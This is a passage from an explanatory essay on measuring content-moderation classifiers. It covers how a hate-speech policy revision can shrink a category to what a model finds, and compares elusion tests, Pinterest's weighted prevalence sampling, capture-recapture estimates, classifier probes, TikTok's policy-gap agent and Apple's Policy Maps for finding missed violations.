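The policy delta shows which cases left a category, but not whether they left because the model couldn't find them. For a hint, a team can split the items that experts first judged to be violations into those that still count under the new definition and those that don't. It can then compare what share of each group the model retrieved before the revision. In the invented example, the team that rewrote its definition around slurs and explicit threats kept the 600 open violations, of which the model had retrieved 95%, and dropped the 400 coded ones, of which the model had retrieved 5%.

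This gap also determines how much the edit raises recall when the model stays the same. Let $r_{\text{stay}}$ and $r_{\text{leave}}$ be the two retrieval rates, and $q$ the share of the original violations that leave. Recall was $(1-q)\,r_{\text{stay}} + q\,r_{\text{leave}}$ under the old definition and is $r_{\text{stay}}$ under the new one, so the edit alone raises it by

$$q\,(r_{\text{stay}} - r_{\text{leave}})$$

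In the example, that is 0.4 × 90, or 36 percentage points, which is the whole rise from 59% to 95%. A team that had also retrained its model could subtract this amount from the total gain to see how much better the model had become at finding the cases that stayed in the category.

The comparison works only with violations that the team found without the model's help. If the model had retrieved all of them, both retrieval rates would be 100% regardless of the edit. It also requires the model from before the revision, because a model retrained on the new definition should miss the cases that the revision removed from the category.

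A large gap is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the team dropped cases because the model missed them. If experts had mislabeled some harmless posts as hateful, a good model would give those posts low scores. When the experts corrected their mistakes, nearly all the posts removed from the category would be ones the model had correctly left out. Unclear cases can also produce a gap. A clarification is most likely to move these cases, and Nakamura and colleagues found that models agree with people less often on them. But they measured agreement, not retrieval, so their figures don't show how large a gap to expect from a sound revision.

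Small numbers make the comparison less certain. If an edit removes only ten violations from the category and the model had retrieved four of them, the true retrieval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. A small gap doesn't prove that the edit was right, since a team can mistakenly drop cases that its model finds easily.

The team therefore has to read the cases the revision removed from the category. It can mix the ones the model retrieved with the ones it missed, hide which are which, and ask people to give a reason for excluding each. "Quotes a slur to condemn it" applies whether or not the model found the post. "Too hard to label consistently" is more worrying, especially if people give it mainly for posts the model missed.

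### Can the category and the instrument correct each other?

Ruling out any influence of the model on the category would be a mistake, because scientists have often improved their concepts and instruments together. In *Inventing temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang (2007) examines how scientists in the 18th and 19th centuries learned to judge thermometers without relying circularly on the thermometers themselves. He calls this process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, people start from an imperfect position instead of a solid foundation, then use what they learn to correct it.

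One example is Fahrenheit's attempt to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's own temperature affected the result, so the vessel ideally had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was still unknown. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and then starting the vessel at the measured temperature the next time.

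If the correct answer is 60 degrees, the vessel starts at 50, and its temperature accounts for a tenth of each reading, the first three readings are 59, 59.9 and 59.99. The error shrinks because nine tenths of every reading comes from the fluids. If the vessel determined the whole reading, every repetition would give 50.

In a refinement loop, the current definition is like the vessel, and outside evidence, such as user complaints, is like the fluids.

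Comparing instruments can also expose problems. *Inventing Temperature* gives an example in which thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agreed at 0°C and 100°C, but when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C. Two definitions of hate speech might likewise agree on open slurs and obviously harmless posts but differ on posts that compare people to vermin. A team could choose its own set of posts as fixed points, including some coded insults, and require an explicit decision before any edit changes how those posts are classified.

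One proposal for choosing between thermometers was to prefer the one that made the laws of thermal physics simplest. Hate speech has no comparable laws, so a team judging changes to a hate speech policy needs another standard of improvement, such as whether the policy covers the posts that harm the people they target.

Psychiatric diagnosis is perhaps a closer comparison. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* recommends revising diagnoses by epistemic iteration, and argues that this will eventually succeed from any starting point if each revision improves the classification's performance. But performance is hard to measure, because recall under the current definition can rise when a policy stops covering cases it should cover. Steady improvement can also end before reaching the best result, as it does for a classifier that only refines the boundary of "open slur".

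*AI ethics in computational psychiatry* describes how a successful series of revisions could make diagnoses worse in some respects. Behavior and biology are often easier to measure than a patient's conscious experience, and may allow more reliable diagnoses. Researchers who concentrate on them could make progress with some symptoms while neglecting others that are harder to assess. According to the paper, this risk is partly speculative and doesn't outweigh the potential benefits.

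It also cites George Engel, who pioneered the biopsychosocial model of illness. Engel thought it could be reasonable to set an area aside for practical reasons, but he warned that the area might end up "permanently excluded, if not forgotten altogether", and that this was more likely the more successful the narrow approach became.

A platform whose model can't find coded insults could reduce this risk by keeping them in its systematized concept and recording that it doesn't currently enforce that part of the policy. Prevalence and recall figures would still count the insults, and the team would have a reason to try again with a better model.

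## How can a team find the violations its model does not retrieve?

To count the violations it doesn't enforce against, a team has to find some of them, and the obvious place to look is among the messages the model did not retrieve. Lawyers run a similar check called an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents that a search left out. Courts sometimes require one, as in a case on FindLaw where a company had to test the documents that its search queries had not hit.

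### Random checks of unflagged messages

In the invented example, 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 messages were violations, and the model found 590 of them. If it flagged 2,000 messages in all, the other 998,000 contain the 410 violations it missed, 380 of them coded. The share of unflagged messages that are violations, called elusion, is 0.041%.

If $e$ is the elusion rate and $n$ the number of messages in a random sample, the chance that the sample contains no violations is $(1-e)^n$. For a sample of 1,000, that is

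$$(1 - 0.00041)^{1000} \approx 0.66$$

So about two times in three, reviewers would read 1,000 messages and find nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the sample has to be much larger:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00041)} \approx 7{,}300$$

Even a sample of that size would contain only about three violations on average.

Legal teams customarily sample 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says is enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. But two percent of 998,000 messages is about 20,000, nearly 50 times the number of violations the model missed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success.

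What can a team conclude from a sample with no violations? Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give an exact limit. With 95% confidence, the elusion rate is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If reviewers find no violations in a sample of 1,000 unflagged messages, the limit is 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed violations, and the model's recall could be as low as 17%. Finding none in 7,300 messages would show that recall was at least 59%. To show that it was at least 95%, reviewers would have to read about 90,000 messages and find none.

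Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that labels on flagged messages can't replace this work, however many there are. If every unflagged message were a violation, reviewers who read only flagged messages would see exactly what they see now, so their labels can't rule this out. To rule out $m$ or more missed violations among $N_0$ unflagged messages, any valid method needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $N_0/m$.

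Their guarantees depend on correct labels and a fixed standard for applying them, so the reviewers have to apply the original definition. If they used the version rewritten around slurs and explicit threats, only 30 of the unflagged messages would count as violations, and a sample of 7,300 would contain none of them about four times in five. The team could then report a successful test while missing 380 coded messages.

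A sample also can't test more than one version of the model. If the team finds a coded message and retrains the model to catch others like it, it needs a new sample to measure the improvement.

### Messages that reviewers have already rejected

An elusion test can't find violations that the model flagged and a reviewer then labeled harmless. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented legal case. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents as relevant, reject 750,000 and leave four million unread. An elusion test suggests that the unread documents include 80,000 relevant ones, which puts recall at 76%. But when second reviewers check all three groups, they find that 40% of the rejected documents were relevant and some of the accepted ones were not, so recall is actually 37%.

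Real cases can differ almost as much. An ACEDS article quotes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier labels, recall was 64%. Reviewers had rejected relevant documents, and the program had been trained on those wrong labels. The article's author has advised plaintiffs in disputes over such tests, but courts in two large cases have also required samples from all three piles.

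If the team excluded all 20 coded messages that reviewers treated as borderline, the rejected pile would contain 1,430 messages, and 1.4% of them would be coded violations. That is about 34 times the rate among unflagged messages. A second reviewer who read 200 of the rejected messages under the original definition would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Rereading rejected messages is probably the easiest first check for a team worried that its category has narrowed, but it won't reveal a code that the model never flags.

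### Pinterest's prevalence estimates

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content each day. Existing safety models help choose which posts to label, and a language model labels them, which makes large samples affordable.

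The usual settings give each post $j$ a weight based on its views $C_j$ and its risk score $s_j$:

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps every viewed post's chance of selection above zero. On each draw, that chance is $p_j$, the post's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the $i$th selected post violates the policy and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated prevalence is

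$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ cancels the effect of the scores. If two posts have the same number of views but one is a tenth as likely to be selected, the less likely one counts ten times as much when it is selected. The estimate is therefore right on average, apart from a small error in small samples, even if the scores are poor. In three policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations with this method as with sampling by views alone.

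This sampling method helps much less with violations that the model's scores don't detect. Suppose that all messages in the example have the same number of views, and that the model gives open violations a score of 0.9 and everything else, including coded violations, a score of 0.03. In 10,000 draws, the sample would contain about 177 open violations, compared with six in a simple random sample, and about four coded ones, the same as in a random sample. Each coded violation would count 30 times as much as an open one, so the estimate would still be right on average. But with so few of them, the estimated number of coded violations could easily be 200 or 600 instead of 400. If the model gave coded messages lower scores than ordinary harmless ones, they would appear even less often.

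When Dobi and colleagues simulated a loss of score quality, the average error stayed below 0.3%, but the range of uncertainty widened by up to 63%. They made the scores worse for violations in general, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the scores fail for only one kind of violation.

The sample could also mislead a team that reads it to learn what the category contains, because open violations would outnumber coded ones by more than 40 to one. The team could avoid this by first reading the lowest-scoring violations, which are the ones the model is worst at detecting.

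Mistakes by the labeler are a separate problem, because weighting can't correct them. If the labeler recognizes a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless posts, the measured prevalence is

$$\theta^{(L)} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms has a large effect on the measured prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Missed violations and false alarms can also cancel out. A labeler that recognized every open violation and no coded ones would have an $r$ of 60% in the example. If it also wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless messages, it would measure a prevalence of 0.1%, the true figure.

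To detect such errors, Pinterest has people label a random part of the same sample. A team that knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true prevalence. But estimating $r$ requires enough human-labeled violations of every kind, and the labelers have to recognize them.

Pinterest applies the policy in force at the time, but it keeps a record of policy versions and periodically relabels old samples so that figures from before and after a policy change remain comparable. A team could also do the reverse and label part of each new sample under the old definition, which costs little if a language model does the labeling.

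### Searching by hand

People can look for violations without using the model's ranking. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) compares active learning with "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each class. Attenberg and Provost were working for a company that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech, pornography and other objectionable content. In some categories, such pages could be as rare as one in ten million.

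Classifiers trained on the search results improved much faster on all six datasets. On one, a collection of newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling worked well at first and then stalled, apparently because it missed whole groups of relevant posts, as in the Reuters experiments. It was still missing some of these groups even after the classifier's overall score had become very good.

Finding an example can take longer than labeling one. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave about the same improvement per dollar when finding an example cost eight times as much as labeling one. In the company's experience, workers could find several hundred pages for about twice the cost of labeling the same number.

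However, Attenberg and Provost only simulated the searches, by drawing at random from examples whose labels they already knew. A real searcher may think of some kinds of hate speech and not others. Attenberg and Provost found that fixed filters, such as lists of phrases, were more biased than human searchers. If a team uses the same filter to collect its test data, the test will miss the same violations the filter does.

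In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked five data scientists who knew a collection of Amazon reviews to suggest searches for several categories. Most of the queries worked, but "cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes" found no film or television reviews among 10,000 documents, so even people who know their data can be wrong about the words in it.

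Searching for the first few examples helped a lot with film and television reviews, the rarest category at about 6% of the collection, but made little difference to the other three categories.

The researchers also found that the labels that improve a classifier fastest give misleading estimates of its performance, because they are not a random sample. After 200 labels for documents the classifier was unsure about, the estimated F1 score was more than 0.1 too low in three of the four tasks. Starting with a search made the estimates too high at first. When the researchers chose two of every ten documents at random and used only those for the estimate, the bias shrank but the estimate became noisier.

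This remedy wouldn't work for hate speech. If two in ten of 200 labels go to random posts, the team labels 40 of them, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, the chance that they include any violation is only about 4%. A team can still use search to discover what belongs in its category, but it needs a separate, much larger random sample to measure recall.

Search also depends on knowing what to look for. A reviewer can't search for a code they have never heard of, although a researcher who follows hate groups might know dozens.

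### User reports and outside experts

User reports can reveal violations that a searcher wouldn't think to look for. Attenberg and Provost mention an advertiser who complained about a set of web pages where her ad had appeared, and those pages became training data.

But user reports also miss violations. At Pinterest, the prevalence of violations was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that people underreport many harms and that some users don't report content they were looking for. If a coded insult circulates mainly among people who enjoy it, nobody may report it. The people it targets might recognize it, but they may never see it.

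Outside experts can help because they may already know the codes. A team can ask them for examples before showing them any of the model's retrievals, so that the retrievals don't influence which examples they think of.

### Estimating the total from two channels

When two channels find violations independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many there are altogether. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. If the first channel finds $n_1$ violations, the second finds $n_2$ and both find $m$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

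$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the example, the model finds 590 of the 1,000 violations. Suppose users report 100 violations and are equally likely to report one whether or not the model found it. The model should then have found 59 of those 100. The estimated total is 590 × 100 / 59, or 1,000, which is the true number.

Now suppose users also notice open violations more easily, and report 90 open and 10 coded ones. On average, the model will have found about 86 of these 100. The estimated total falls to 686, and the model's recall appears to be 86% instead of 59%. The model and the users miss many of the same messages, so the large overlap in what they find makes it look as if little remains to be found.

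If the second channel is good at finding what the first one misses, the estimated total will be too high instead of too low. Suppose experts in coded language contribute 20 open and 80 coded violations. The model will have found about 23 of these, and the estimated total will be about 2,600. An overestimate is still a useful warning, because it shows that experts are finding many violations that the model doesn't.

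Two guard models would be a poor pair of channels, since they often miss the same responses.

Legal researchers have adapted a related method to decide when to stop reviewing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents reviewers haven't found. Ordinary continuous active learning doesn't produce suitable data, so the method samples documents in its own way. In simulations, a cautious version reached similar recall to earlier methods with less reviewing. The estimate would still miss any kind of document that has almost no chance of being selected.

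### Using models to find what other models miss

A classifier's internal state sometimes contains information that its verdict doesn't use. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on the internal states of three safety classifiers to predict when the classifiers' verdicts conflicted with a written policy. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. An LLM judge supplied the correct answers, though the researchers also checked the results against human labels.

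The probes can only use what the classifier has already encoded. They also need labeled examples of the mistakes, so a team couldn't train them on a kind of violation it had never seen. Sandoval and Topcu did use them to detect new kinds of harm in a stream of traffic, but the new kind made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic by the time the alarm went off, while coded violations make up 0.04% of the messages in the example.

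Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Fall Short*, describe an agent at TikTok that looks for problems its policies don't cover yet. It works in four steps:

1. A language model judges whether a video might have a certain kind of problem, such as clickbait, and discards the ones that seem normal.
2. It discards videos that the existing policy already covers.
3. It groups the remaining videos into variants of known problems and entirely new ones.
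4. It writes a policy for each group, which people then review.

In the first step, the model evaluates videos against the policy's purpose as well as its wording. For clickbait, it checks whether a video attracts engagement by deception, treats other creators unfairly or disappoints viewers. In this way it has found clickbait that the written definition doesn't cover, such as a new kind in the form of games and interactive choices.

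The first step also limits what the agent can discover, because videos that the model classifies as normal are never grouped. Recall at this step was 89% for clickbait and 81% for disturbing content, apparently averaged over normal and problematic videos. The test videos included only six new kinds of problem, all of which people had already recognized.

The agent still improved on the old policy. When TikTok trained a classifier on labels made under the new clickbait policy, the share of views going to videos with new problems fell from 0.0047% to 0.0040%. So the agent can widen a category beyond its original written definition and what the older classifiers detect. But its first step would probably discard a coded insult made of ordinary words, unless the language model could recognize the code.

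### Policy maps

A tool can help people notice gaps themselves instead of leaving discovery to an agent. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Apple that displays a model's inputs and outputs as points on a map, with similar texts close together. Users can look for clusters that no policy covers, define a concept such as "disputed territories", and write rules for it. A language model also suggests concepts.

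Twelve of Apple's safety experts tried the tool on 400 emails and text messages that testers had written to provoke bad summaries. The experts first looked for gaps in a written list of harms, and four found none. When they then used the map, all 12 found gaps. By then they had already spent time thinking about the problem, and the study had no comparison group, so the map may not explain all of the improvement.

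The experts all worked with the same 400 messages, yet 28 of the 31 concepts they defined were distinct. This suggests that a team can identify many more concepts by asking more people. Some of the experts' rules made policies less strict. For example, one expert wanted the system to summarize threats with a warning instead of blocking them, because the recipient might need to know about the danger.

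The language model's suggestions were less complete. Lam and colleagues took a dataset with 18 known categories of harm, hid eight of them and checked whether the tool would suggest the missing ones. It recovered an average of 40% of the hidden categories per attempt and 72.5% over three attempts. It repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories. They think this may be because their prompt asked for harms, and these categories are less obviously harmful than violence. The suggestions may therefore repeat the assumptions in the prompt, and running the tool again would not necessarily help.

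Once an expert defines a concept, a language model finds the cases that match it. Its measured recall averaged 99.2% across ten concepts, but the researchers checked nearly all the cases it had matched and only about one in 22 of the rest. The reported figures are consistent with a single missed case in the whole test. Pinterest's weighting method would count that case as more than 20, so the true recall could be quite a bit lower.

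The map also can't show what its data lack, such as coded insults if none of the testers thought of them.

### What the methods cost

The costs are hard to compare because the methods produce different things, but rough figures are possible:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Random check of unflagged messages | About 2,400 human labels per missed violation in the example |
| Second look at rejected messages | About 70 human labels per coded violation in the example |
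| Pinterest's method | About 2,500 labels per coded violation in the example, at about 5% of the cost of human labels |
| Human search | About two labels' worth of work per page in Attenberg and Provost's experience |
| TikTok's agent | 12.5 GPU-hours a day for 30,000 videos, plus about a week of human review per policy update |
| Concept suggestions for a policy map | $0.13 and about a minute per run on 338 examples, plus the experts' time |

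TikTok's agent cut the average time for a policy update from 25.8 days to 7.7, most of which was human review. At Pinterest's prices, having a language model label 7,300 messages would cost about as much as 365 human labels. That is good value only if the model recognizes coded insults. Otherwise, it will miss them, and the sample will look clean no matter how much the team spends on model labels.

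Human search seems to take the least work per example, but only when a team already knows what to search for. Finding the first coded message may take thousands of labels or a conversation with the right expert. Once someone has recognized it, the team can search for the same code, look at who else uses it and retrain the model on the results, so finding the next hundred should take far less work.
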